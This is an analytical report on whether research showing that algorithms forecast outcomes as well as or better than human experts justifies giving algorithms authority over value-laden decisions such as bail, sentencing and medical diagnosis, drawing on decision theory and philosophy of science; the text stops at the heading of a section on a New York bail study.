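# Does evidence that algorithms out-predict people apply to value-laden decisions reserved for humans?

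## The record of algorithms against human judgment, and the argument built on it

Research on clinical versus statistical prediction, a field almost a century old, compares experts' forecasts with those produced by a formula. "Clinical" prediction is made by any expert who weighs the facts of a case informally, such as a psychiatrist, a parole interviewer or a bank's loan officer. "Statistical" prediction (also called "actuarial" or "mechanical") uses a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts. The procedure can be a tally on paper or a machine-learning model, which is a formula that a computer works out from past cases. In most comparisons, the formula has matched the expert or done better.

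Experts also make decisions that are only partly forecasts. A judge passing sentence must decide what punishment the crime deserves as well as predict what the offender may do next. Law, custom or argument reserves many such decisions for humans, and these are called *reserved decisions* here. The reason may be that people dispute the values at stake, that nobody has stated the goal, or that it matters who decides as well as what results. Whether the forecasting record gives any reason to hand reserved decisions to algorithms depends first on what that record contains.

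### How a formula and a person compete on the same cases

In a *prediction task*, a person or algorithm estimates an outcome that can later be observed, such as whether a defendant returns to court. The *measured outcome* is the recorded variable against which researchers score the estimates. It is often a *proxy*, a stand-in for something harder to measure. Rearrests, for example, are a proxy for crimes, which courts cannot count because many go unreported.

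Researchers compare experts with formulas by collecting both forecasts for a set of cases and calculating which came closer to what happened. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, restate two rules for these comparisons that the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed in 1954. Both sides should work from the same data, and the formula's measured accuracy should not be inflated by chance patterns in the sample used to build it. Researchers have often broken the first rule, nearly always in the expert's favour, by giving the expert all the formula's data plus something more, such as an interview with the person. If the formula still predicts better, the result is stronger evidence for it, but if the expert does, the reason could be either better judgment or the extra information.

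One of their examples comes from Pennsylvania, where the parole board reached 743 final decisions on prisoners whom its staff had interviewed in 1977 and 1978. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. The interviewers had also rated each prisoner's prospects, including the risk of future crime. Within a year, the board counted about a quarter of the parolees as failures, for example because they had absconded, returned to prison or broken a condition of parole. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above .06 with any of the outcomes, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts from the file (type of offence, number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules) had a correlation of .22. This was better than the interviewers' ratings but still weak, since a correlation of .22 accounts for only roughly 5%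 of the variation in the outcome.

### From Meehl's review to the 136 studies

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison of algorithmic and human prediction to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each, such as the nature of the crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, and Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the hit rates for two of them. Their predictions of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count, and their predictions of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. The psychiatrists had also set aside cases they found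 doubtful, whereas the count gave a forecast for everyone.

In a study published in 1943, Sarbin compared counsellors' forecasts of the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota with forecasts from an equation. A clerk entered two numbers for each student into the equation, school rank and an aptitude score. The counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers, further test results, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. Among the men, the counsellors' forecasts correlated .35 with actual grades and the equation's .45; among the women, the figures were .69 and .70. In 1954 Meehl saw no significant difference between the two methods, but Grove and Meehl later described the gap among the men as significant.

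Meehl's book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), reviewed 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better, and Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie. Meehl did not claim a general law. Nearly all the studies concerned one of three outcomes: success in training or schooling, return to crime, and recovery from a major psychosis. He added that readers knew too little about the clinicians' skill, and that some researchers had tested an equation on the same people whose data they had used to set its weights.

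Grove later led a far larger review, which found 136 English-language studies since the 1920s that compared at least one human forecast of health or behaviour with a mechanical one, with 617 separate comparisons in all. His team excluded studies in which the two forecasts covered different people, or in which each drew on information the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the expert had all the information the formula used and more. The team counted a study as a win for either side only if the median difference within it reached a set size, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that test, the formula won 64 studies, the expert won 8, and 64 were ties.

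The full analysis was published as *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000). Mechanical forecasts were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and people were clearly better in a small minority. In the 1996 count, experts did better in eight studies. Those studies have no obvious feature in common, such as a field or type of expert, and Grove and Meehl attributed the results to sampling error and to the experts' extra information. Longer experience and more training made little difference to people's accuracy.

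The outcomes included diagnosis, response to treatment, success in a job or a course, adjustment to army or prison life, parole violation, violence and the bankruptcy of firms. Grove's team could use a study only if it yielded a correlation, a hit rate or a similar figure for both the algorithm and the human judges. This rule is sensible for a meta-analysis, but it excluded decisions with no scorable outcome, so the 136 studies are a sample of prediction tasks only.

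Some of the measured outcomes were themselves human judgments. In Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, the therapy staff met after treatment to judge how far each patient had recovered, and their judgment served as the outcome. Grove and Meehl suspect that this inflated the psychiatrists' score. Even so, a 30-item rating scale correctly predicted 90% of the full remissions, while the psychiatrists predicted 52%. When the outcome is a human judgment, a formula can score highly by predicting that judgment, whether or not the judgment is right.

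Dawes and colleagues explain why experts predict less well than formulas by splitting an expert's judgments into three parts. One part varies randomly when the same expert sees the same file again. A weighted sum of the facts in the file can reproduce the second part. The third is consistent but follows no weighted sum, so it is where one would expect to find intuition. In the research they cite, only the second part correlates with what later happens. The random part is one form of *noise*, which is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by one person or several. A fixed formula has no noise of this kind, and it works well even with rough weights, as long as each fact counts in the right direction. The subject matter also favors the formula, because so much of a parolee's first year depends on luck that an expert's finer distinctions mostly don't help predict the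 outcome.

### Ties and trade-offs in medicine

Medicine fits the pattern less well. Dawes and colleagues themselves list exceptions, among them a scoring system for intensive care, APACHE-II, that forecast less accurately than a specialist who had examined the patients. (A successor, APACHE-III, did better than such judgment at forecasting who would survive to leave hospital.)

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, examined short scores and checklists that help doctors decide whether a patient has a disease. They found 31 studies of 13 conditions, about half of them on blood clots in the lungs or legs, with 46 comparisons between a rule and clinicians. They assessed missed diagnoses and false alarms separately. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar share of cases, and in nine of those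 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. In two, the rule missed fewer cases but raised more false alarms. In the other eight, the rule missed more cases, and fewer false alarms made up for this in only two. No rule both missed a smaller share of cases and cleared more patients than the clinicians did, and Sanders and colleagues conclude that the rules are rarely superior.

In one of the lung-clot studies, which had 8,138 emergency patients, clinicians put 67% at low risk, and 3.0% of that group turned out to have a clot. A strict checklist cleared only 24%, and 1.3% of that group had one. The checklist misses fewer clots but sends many more healthy people for further tests. Sanders and colleagues think most differences between rules and clinicians probably come from cut-offs of this sort, so which method is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The evidence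 is also rather weak. They rated 27 of the 31 studies at high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts, and in many they could not tell whether the researchers who applied the rule already knew the diagnosis, knowledge that would favour the rule.

Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), clinicians and a model predicted which infants of very low birth weight would fail to grow properly. The clinicians' median score was 52 out of 100 and the model's was 79. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025), psychiatrists and a model predicted which patients' symptoms would go into remission, and they performed about equally well, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.59. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than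 to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so both did only slightly better than chance.

The 2015 review and Grove's 136 studies can both be right. Nearly half of Grove's studies were also ties, and a method that counts two kinds of error separately will show a trade-off where a single accuracy figure would show a winner. Together, they support the conclusion that formulas usually do about as well as experts on outcomes of this type, but one has to check each task to learn whether they do better.

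### Three questions about a risk tool

Even if a formula clearly beat experts, that would not show what happens when an expert uses it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the evidence on risk tools in criminal courts, which are score sheets or programs that estimate whether someone will miss a court date or offend again. They ask separately whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a judge working without it, and whether judges decide better when they have it.

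In their notation, *Y* is the outcome, for instance rearrest, and *X* is the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. The tool's forecast, *f*(*X*), depends only on those facts. The judge's forecast is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for informative things that the judge can see and the tool cannot, such as signs of remorse, and *ε* for distractions such as fatigue or the defendant's manner. The judge's decision, *D*, may rest on more than a forecast. To test whether the tool predicts the outcome, researchers compare *f*(*X*) with *Y*. To test whether it beats people, they check whether *f*(*X*) or *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*) is closer to *Y*. To test whether it helps, they compare *D* with and without the tool.

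The tools predict moderately better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one systematic review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, and another of nine sentencing tools with AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In the sentencing studies with more than 500 people, the range narrows to 0.57 to 0.75. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi prefer AUC to plain accuracy because, if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that always forecasts no reoffending is more than 95% accurate but useless. However, AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, so that 20% of the people to whom it assigns a 10% risk may go on to offend. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) warns that such a model can do harm in medical use despite a high AUC. Of 71 medical modelling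 studies it discusses, 56 reported no calibration figures and only one measured clinical usefulness.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results on whether the tools beat people. Lay volunteers in experiments sometimes match a tool, but they read summaries with only the relevant facts. In one well-known experiment, they also learned after every case whether they had been right, feedback that judges don't get. In studies of real courts, researchers cannot observe what detained defendants would have done if released. They also cannot simply infer a judge's forecast from the decision, which may reflect aims besides risk. A simulation with New York bail data suggested large gains from a machine-learning model. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, produced more false positives than the judges did, which would have meant needlessly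 harsh cash bail.

There is less evidence on whether the tools improve decisions, and it is less encouraging. In the first randomized field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of those studies were at serious risk of bias.

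An answer to one of the three questions does not settle the others. Suppose a tool ranks defendants with an AUC of 0.70. It has real predictive power, but a judge who reaches 0.72 on the same defendants predicts better. If the judge reaches only 0.65, the tool predicts better, but decisions may stay the same because the judge ignores it, or get worse because the judge overrides it in the wrong cases. A tool that predicts worse than the judge overall could still help if it errs on different defendants. Angelova and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges appeared to make good use of case details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which has little predictive value. In the psychosis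 study, psychiatrists had an AUC of 0.58 both before and after they saw the model's forecast.

Researchers nonetheless often treat evidence about prediction as evidence about benefit to patients. Of the 56 cancer studies covered by *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (2025), 40 assessed a model's usefulness to clinicians and patients by comparing its performance with that of clinicians. These comparisons are evidence about who predicts better, but a hospital needs a different study to find out whether its patients will fare better with the model.

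### The transfer argument

Each of the three questions takes *Y* as given and leaves aside whether *Y* is what the decision is for. That is not a defect in forecasting. Meehl even thought the forecasting record created an ethical duty. In a short 1986 paper, which Pollock also quotes, he argued that a professional who forecasts something important about a student, an offender or a patient acts unethically by using the less efficient method at ten times the price. His argument was about forecasts, and it takes several more steps to conclude that algorithms should have authority over decisions reserved for humans. This report calls the whole inference the *transfer argument*, and its steps are easier to examine when written out.

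1. Algorithms do at least as well as people on measured outcomes.
2. The measured outcome captures what matters in the reserved decision, or someone can weigh the rest separately.
3. What makes people err on prediction tasks makes them err on the reserved decision too.
4. Some standard separates better reserved decisions from worse ones.
5. Whoever decides better by that standard should decide.

If all five premises hold, an algorithm that decides better should make the decision. The 136 studies are evidence for premise 1. Research on why experts predict less accurately than formulas gives some support to premise 3, but it comes from prediction tasks, and premise 3 is the claim that the same faults do the same damage in other tasks. Neither body of work tests premises 2, 4 or 5.

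The argument is at its strongest in a bail case. A man charged with shoplifting has twice failed to appear in court. The law allows the judge to consider only the risk that he will flee or be arrested again, as it did for the judges in the New York study. The court records both events, so premise 2 nearly holds. The forecast does not determine the *weights*, i.e. how much each good or bad result counts. Someone still has to decide how many people who would have returned to court the judge may detain to prevent one missed hearing. Given those weights, the rest of the judge's job is a forecast, which makes premise 3 plausible, and the statute supplies much of the standard that premise 4 needs. Premise 5 still needs an argument, but the dispute over it would be fairly narrow.

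Sentencing is different because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, it ordinarily takes in just retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of another crime. Suppose a woman of 58 with no criminal record drives home drunk and kills a cyclist. A risk tool that relies on age and criminal history will probably give her a low score, and the score may well be correct. But a record of her later arrests cannot show whether she got the sentence she deserved, or whether it deterred other people from driving drunk. Retribution and the deterrence of others are therefore *omitted aims*, things that the decision should serve and that the measured outcome leaves out. The second half of premise 2 allows for this, since the judge could weigh the tool's forecast alongside the other aims. However, the success of formulas at forecasting rearrest is not evidence about who would do that weighing well.

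Premise 3 also becomes harder to apply. If one judge would give her two years and another six, the gap could be noise, the same fault that makes experts less accurate when they forecast grades or parole violations. It could also come from a considered disagreement about how much punishment a death caused by recklessness deserves. The problem for premise 4 is a *contested standard*, a test of a good decision on which informed, reasonable people disagree. A judge who punishes according to desert and a judge who punishes to discourage others can agree on every fact about her and still rank the two sentences differently. An *open-ended task*, work whose goal or test of success nobody has fully stated beforehand, raises a problem at premise 1. Someone drafting a new sentencing policy for drunk driving, for instance, may have no agreed measured outcome for that premise to refer to.

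Premise 5 introduces *legitimacy*, a decider's right to decide, which is separate from how good the decision is and whether people accept it. A retired judge watching from the public gallery would have no right to send the woman to prison, even if he chose a wiser sentence than the judge on the bench and everyone in the courtroom agreed that it was wiser.

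## Separating the forecast from the weighing of outcomes

Under premise 2 of the transfer argument, someone can weigh omitted aims separately. This works only if a decision can be split into a forecast, which an algorithm can supply, and a weighing of results, which stays with a person. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, splits decisions in this way.

### The expected-value rule and a bail threshold

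The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest *expected value*, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates the rule with someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, which makes the probability that it holds 80%. If skating is worth +1 and a soaking −1, trying the ice has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Staying off has a value of 0, so the skater should try it. Someone who gives the ice the same chance of holding but minds a soaking five times as much gets 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and should stay off.

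Bail works the same way, with harms in place of values. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will miss court if released, *H* the harm of a missed court date and *D* the harm of detaining him, and suppose for simplicity that detention always gets him to court. Release has an expected harm of *p* × *H*, while detention is certain to do harm *D*. The judge should detain him when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, which is when *p* exceeds *D*/*H*. Only the ratio matters, so *H* can be set at 1. If the defendant's risk is 35%, release has an expected harm of 0.35, so a judge who puts *D* at 0.2 should detain him and a judge who puts it at 0.5 should release him. Both judges can accept the same forecast as accurate, and they can't learn which *D* is right from a study of the tool's accuracy.

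A more accurate tool could still reduce the two judges' disagreement. Suppose that 100 defendants all appear to have a 35% risk of missing court, and that 35 of them will miss it. The first judge detains all 100 and the second releases all 100. If a perfect tool identified the 35, both judges would detain them and release the other 65, and only someone who put *D* above 1 would object. The weights therefore matter most when forecasts are most uncertain, and pretrial tools, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, leave a great deal of uncertainty.

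The rule above counts detention as equally harmful whether or not the defendant would have come back to court. Someone might instead count it as harmful only if he would have. The expected harm of detention is then (1 − *p*) × *D*, and the threshold becomes *D*/(*D* + *H*). With *D* at 0.5, the threshold drops from 50% to 33%, so the defendant at 35% is now jailed. The two versions of the rule differ over whether jailing a man who would have missed court does him a harm that should count, and neither is more accurate than the other.

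Medical checklists contain thresholds of the same kind. In the lung-clot study with 8,138 patients, the strict checklist cleared roughly 3,500 fewer people than the clinicians did and missed about 140 fewer clots. If everyone who isn't cleared gets a scan, the checklist leads to about 25 extra scans for each extra clot found. It is better for anyone who thinks a missed clot is more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. The ratio can be estimated from the study, but the hospital has to decide whether finding the extra clots is worth the extra scans.

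Some decisions need no threshold. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) answered two critics, Remus and Jenicke, who complained that correlations ignore the costs of different mistakes. He pointed out that a graduate school with a fixed number of places needs only to rank its applicants. That is right, though someone must first set the number. He was less convincing about the critics' other example, telling neurosis from psychosis, where he dismissed their point because they had not specified the costs. Diagnosis, like bail, has no quota, so it requires some view of the costs, even if no one has quantified them.

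### Judgment as the work of finding payoffs

The textbook rule assumes that the decision maker already knows *D* and *H*. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) drop that assumption in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They use "judgment" in a narrow sense, to mean working out what each act would be worth in each possible situation. In one of their examples, a bank that is certain whether a card payment is genuine or fraudulent needs to know only which response is better. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it loses by refusing a genuine customer and how much by paying a thief. In another example, from radiology, a program might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Judgment is then working out what a biopsy, or doing nothing, would be worth in each of the three cases.

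In their model, better prediction can make judgment more or less valuable, depending on how hard the judgment is. For example, a hypothetical patient has one of two equally likely forms of a disease. The standard treatment is worth 6 to her in either case. A new treatment is worth 10 or 0, depending on how she would feel about living with its after-effects, which differ between the two forms. She has to work out its value for each form separately, and before she does, 10 and 0 are equally likely. A perfect test would tell her which form she has.

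If thinking does not reduce the value of her treatment, she considers both forms. Without the test, she will take the new treatment only if she would welcome the result in both forms. The chance of that is one in four, and her expected value is 7. With the test it is 8, so the test is worth 1. If each round of thinking delays treatment and reduces its value by 10%, her best choice without the test is to think about one form and gamble on the other, for an expected value of about 6.1. With the test she expects 7.2, so the test is worth slightly more, about 1.1. If each round reduces the value by 20%, the test is worth only 0.4. At 30%, she will take the standard treatment whatever the test result, so the test is worth nothing.

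Economists call prediction and judgment *complements* when more of one makes the other more valuable, and *substitutes* when it makes the other less valuable. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the two are complements when judgment is below a certain quality and substitutes above it. But in their conclusion they describe them as complements provided that judgment is "not too difficult", which sounds like the reverse. The patient's case shows how both can be true. When thinking is very hard, she doesn't attempt it even with a test result, so neither skill adds to the other. When it is very easy, she can work out every possibility beforehand and has less use for the test. Between these extremes, better prediction makes judgment more valuable.

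This theoretical model assumes that only people can do the judging, which matters a good deal for the transfer argument. Agrawal and colleagues defended the assumption in 2019 on the ground that, beyond rudimentary experiments, an AI had no way to work out a person's values. In a later interview, Euchner and Agrawal's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Agrawal still held that only people can weigh values and trade-offs. But the model cannot prove that judgment must stay with people, because it starts from that premise. Whether an algorithm could predict a person's weights is a separate question. The model does allow machines to apply judgments that people have already made. A self-driving car can act alone because somebody knew what it should do in each situation and programmed it accordingly. A legislature that fixed *D*/*H* by statute would be doing much the same for bail.

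Prat's (2019) *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* applies the distinction to university admissions. An algorithm trained on past students may forecast an applicant's grades fairly well. But the university's long-term success depends on whether its graduates become inspiring, successful and ethical people who add to its reputation and finances, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to this. Prat concludes that better forecasts should prompt university leaders to ask harder questions about what they want from their students, which analysing big data will not answer.

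He may be giving data too small a role. How students with high grades turn out after thirty years is a factual question, and a university could study it over that time. So is the question of how many customers leave a bank after it wrongly refuses their cards. "Judgment" in this model covers both finding out the consequences of an act and deciding how much they matter, and algorithms may well help with the first. That leaves the second, which is a smaller share of the decision than the word "judgment" suggests.

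### The Denver bullets

People split a decision this way in a dispute in Denver. In 1974, the city's police department wanted to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, which it said too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was supposed to flatten on impact. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-points were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets under another name and caused far worse injuries. The city held public hearings, and each side brought in ballistics experts.

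Dawes retells what the psychologists Hammond and Adelman did next, drawing on their own 1976 account. They saw that people arguing for or against particular bullets were mixing up what a bullet does with what the city wanted it to do. Politicians and ballistics experts were each making amateur judgments in the other's field. The psychologists divided the decision into four steps.

1. They asked the policymakers what mattered about a bullet. The answers came down to stopping effectiveness (the chance that someone hit in the torso could not return fire), the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders.
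2. They asked the ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those three points, without recommending one.
3. They asked for weights. The policymakers could not agree on any, so Hammond and Adelman suggested counting all three equally.
4. They combined the experts' ratings with the equal weights and looked for the bullet with the best total.

The winning bullet had more stopping effectiveness than the one the police were using and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the hollow-point the department had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

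The experts' ratings contributed more to this success than the weights did. The new bullet was better than the old one on all three points, so any weights would have favoured the change. Dawes adds in a footnote that only eight bullets were undominated, meaning that no other bullet was at least as good on both stopping effectiveness and harm and better on one. Any set of weights would have picked one of those eight, so the ratings alone eliminated the rest, with no need to agree on values.

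Among the eight, the weights did matter, and equal weights were less neutral than they seem. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, because both depend on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Weighting the three items equally therefore gave penetration about two-thirds of the total weight and stopping effectiveness one-third. That may be a good policy, but it was a choice of values, and two psychologists made it because the people with the authority to do so had failed to agree.

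Dawes presents the case as one more success for simple addition, and his forecasting studies do show that rough formulas work well. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology students correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings of them, though this figure is based on only 23 students. An equally weighted sum of test score, college grades and the college's selectivity correlated .48. Equal weights forecast well because facts that predict success tend to go together, so changing how much each one counts barely alters the ranking. Dawes notes that this seems to hold as long as the facts are not negatively related.

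When undominated options are compared on two criteria, those that score higher on one must score lower on the other, because an option that was better on both would dominate. Suppose three bullets score 9, 6 and 2 for stopping effectiveness and 2, 6 and 9 for safety. With equal weights, the second bullet wins with 12 points to the others' 11. If stopping effectiveness counts double, the first bullet wins and the third comes last, and if safety counts double, the order is reversed. So the finding that rough weights are good enough for forecasting does not carry over to weighing values, where the choice of weights can decide the result.

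The Denver case did not test algorithms against people either, since the ratings came from human experts. But it supports the more general claim in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* that people waste knowledge and quarrel unnecessarily when they fail to separate facts from values. Both sides in Denver had been calling in ballistics experts for their own purposes, and once the experts had a neutral question to answer, most of the bullets were no longer in dispute.

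### Whether a forecast already contains a value judgment

The separation assumes that someone can supply the facts without taking a position on values. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Scientists implicitly make the same decision when they follow the statistical convention of testing at the 5% level, which Rudner describes as a willingness to be wrong one time in twenty.

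Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept hypotheses. Suppose that tests on a sample of polio vaccine make it very probable that the whole batch is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a physician to inoculate children. A single decision to accept or reject the batch would therefore be wrong for one of them. If the scientist gives both the probability instead, each can weigh the consequences of error in their own case, as the two bail judges did with the figure of 35%.

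Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting the probability as *p* means accepting the hypothesis that it is *p*, which again requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and allowed that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

For a risk tool, the problem seems limited. Suppose the 35% figure comes from 200 earlier defendants. Someone has to decide whether 200 is enough to print a number, and that depends on how bad it would be to get the number wrong. But the developer can also print the margin of error, about 28% to 42%. Anywhere in that range, a judge with a threshold of 20% would detain the defendant and a judge with a threshold of 50% would release them. The judges therefore still disagree over *D* despite the uncertainty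 about *p*, and Rudner's argument gives no reason to let the developer choose *D*.

His argument is much stronger against tools that report a category. If a program prints "high risk" for everyone above 30%, whoever wrote it has already set *D*/*H* at 0.3 for any judge who treats the label as a reason to detain. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) find such choices even earlier in the process. Developers fit a machine-learning model by minimizing a *loss*, a measure of how bad its errors are, and they have to choose that measure. According to the paper, they sometimes choose whichever loss is easiest to compute with.

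Suppose a hospital wants to forecast how long patients will stay, and nine patients in ten stay 2 days while the tenth stays 32. A model that minimizes squared errors will forecast the average, 5 days. One that minimizes absolute errors will forecast 2 days. Both models use the same data, and the right choice depends on whether the hospital is more worried about running out of beds or about leaving them empty. The hospital could also apply Jeffrey's remedy here by publishing the whole spread of stays and letting each department plan for itself. Outcomes with only two possibilities, such as appearing in court or not, are easier, because the forecast that minimizes the expected squared error is the true probability.

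Rudner and Jeffrey are closer in practice than their dispute suggests. Rudner thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgments, and the simplest way for a developer to do that is to publish the probability and make the threshold visible to everyone.

### Options that no common scale ranks

Jeffrey put aside the question of whether anyone can justify assigning numbers to values. If nobody can, there may be no *D* for the judge to find. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. Someone is choosing between a career in law and a career in music, and after much thought finds neither better. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law ought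 to settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. Raz took such cases to show that the options can't be compared. Ruth Chang, who developed a related view in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), thinks they can be compared but are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

A judge might think that neither a man losing a month of liberty nor a court full of witnesses wasting a day is clearly worse than the other, and would still think so if there were one more witness. The expected-value rule cannot represent this judgment because it requires an exact rate of exchange between the two harms.

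Much of the separation still holds. The forecast doesn't depend on the exchange rate. People can also rule out bullets that are worse on every count without using an exchange rate, as they did in Denver. A judge can treat some values as limits on what is permissible, for example by refusing to detain anyone whose offence carries no prison term. Laufer and colleagues describe how modellers do the same when they treat an ethical standard as a constraint instead of giving it a weight. Someone who cannot name a single *D* may still be able to name a range. If every value from 0.2 to 0.5 seems defensible, a defendant at 10% risk should be released and one at 70% should be detained, whichever of those values is right.

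The reply does not settle the case of the defendant at 35%, who falls inside the range. A more exact forecast of 36% or a more careful calculation would not help, because there is no further fact about the exchange rate to discover. People will also disagree about where the range ends. If Raz or Chang is right, someone has to choose in these cases, and a method's accuracy in forecasting is no evidence that it chooses well. Chang has argued that a person can settle such a choice by committing to one of the options, which would mean that some weights do not exist until the decision is made.

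### Weights that people form while deciding

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that forecasting and weighing affect each other. *Street-Level AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Kube and colleagues in which people decided which of two households should have priority. Some participants favoured the more vulnerable household, and others went by the outcomes they expected. When people first had to predict outcomes in numbers, about a third of them switched from favouring the more vulnerable household to going by expected outcomes. The language models tested in the paper showed no such shift.

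Forecasting seems to have led people to give outcomes more weight than need, although nothing in the forecast implied that they should. This makes it harder to separate forecasting from the weighing of outcomes. A judge who sees a risk score at the top of every file may likewise come to give risk more weight than she would have chosen. One precaution is to settle the weights before anyone looks at the forecasts. This suits a legislature writing a bail statute better than it suits a judge, because *D* varies from one defendant to the next. If detained, one man may lose his job and another may leave his children with nobody to look after them, and the judge may not know how much that matters to her until she has such a case in front of her.

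Another possibility is to let the forecast and the weighing influence each other openly. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues propose algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help people make the choice they would reach after reflecting as carefully as they could on all the available information. A judge could state a provisional *D*, see which defendants it would send to jail, and revise it if the list appalled her. The forecasts would inform her weights without fixing them, since another judge who started with the same *D* could see the same list and keep it. This is a proposal for how to design such tools, and it would be hard to test whether they improve people's weights without some standard for better weights.

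The experiment also leaves intact the logical distinction between forecasting outcomes and weighing them. About two-thirds of the participants did not change their weighting in this way, and those who did had not learned that they were wrong about any fact. But the experiment does undermine the practical assumption that a court can give a judge a forecast without changing how she weighs the outcomes.

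### What can transfer

An algorithm can supply the probability *p* for a reserved decision whenever it forecasts the outcome well, even if people disagree bitterly about everything else. The evidence that algorithms out-predict people does apply to this part of the decision. A more accurate probability helps judges decide better by their own standards, whether they value liberty very highly or hardly at all.

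The tool must be well calibrated, because the decision depends on whether *p* is above or below *D*/*H*. A good ranking is enough for Dawes's graduate school because it has a fixed number of places. But a judge with a threshold of 15% will wrongly release people whose true risk is 20% if the tool reports it as 10%.

Once someone has set the weights, an algorithm can also apply them. Dawes thinks that people are good at knowing which facts to look for but bad at combining them, and he cites a study by Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors coded features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did predict survival time. The formula combined the features better than the doctors did, and researchers could check this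 against survival time. When a formula combines values, as in Denver, researchers have no later event to check the result against, and a program can be relied on only to do the arithmetic that someone has asked for.

This evidence does not justify letting algorithms choose the weights or which results to count. How much that leaves for people to decide depends on the case. They would decide very little in the shoplifting case if a statute set *D*/*H*, but nearly all of the drunk driver's sentence would still be up to them.

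## What the measured outcome leaves out

To judge a decision by its results, someone has to choose which results to count. The first half of premise 2 assumes that the measured outcome captures what matters. An influential study of bail in New York tested this assumption by checking whether its algorithm did well on the measured outcome at the expense of other aims.

### The New York bail study

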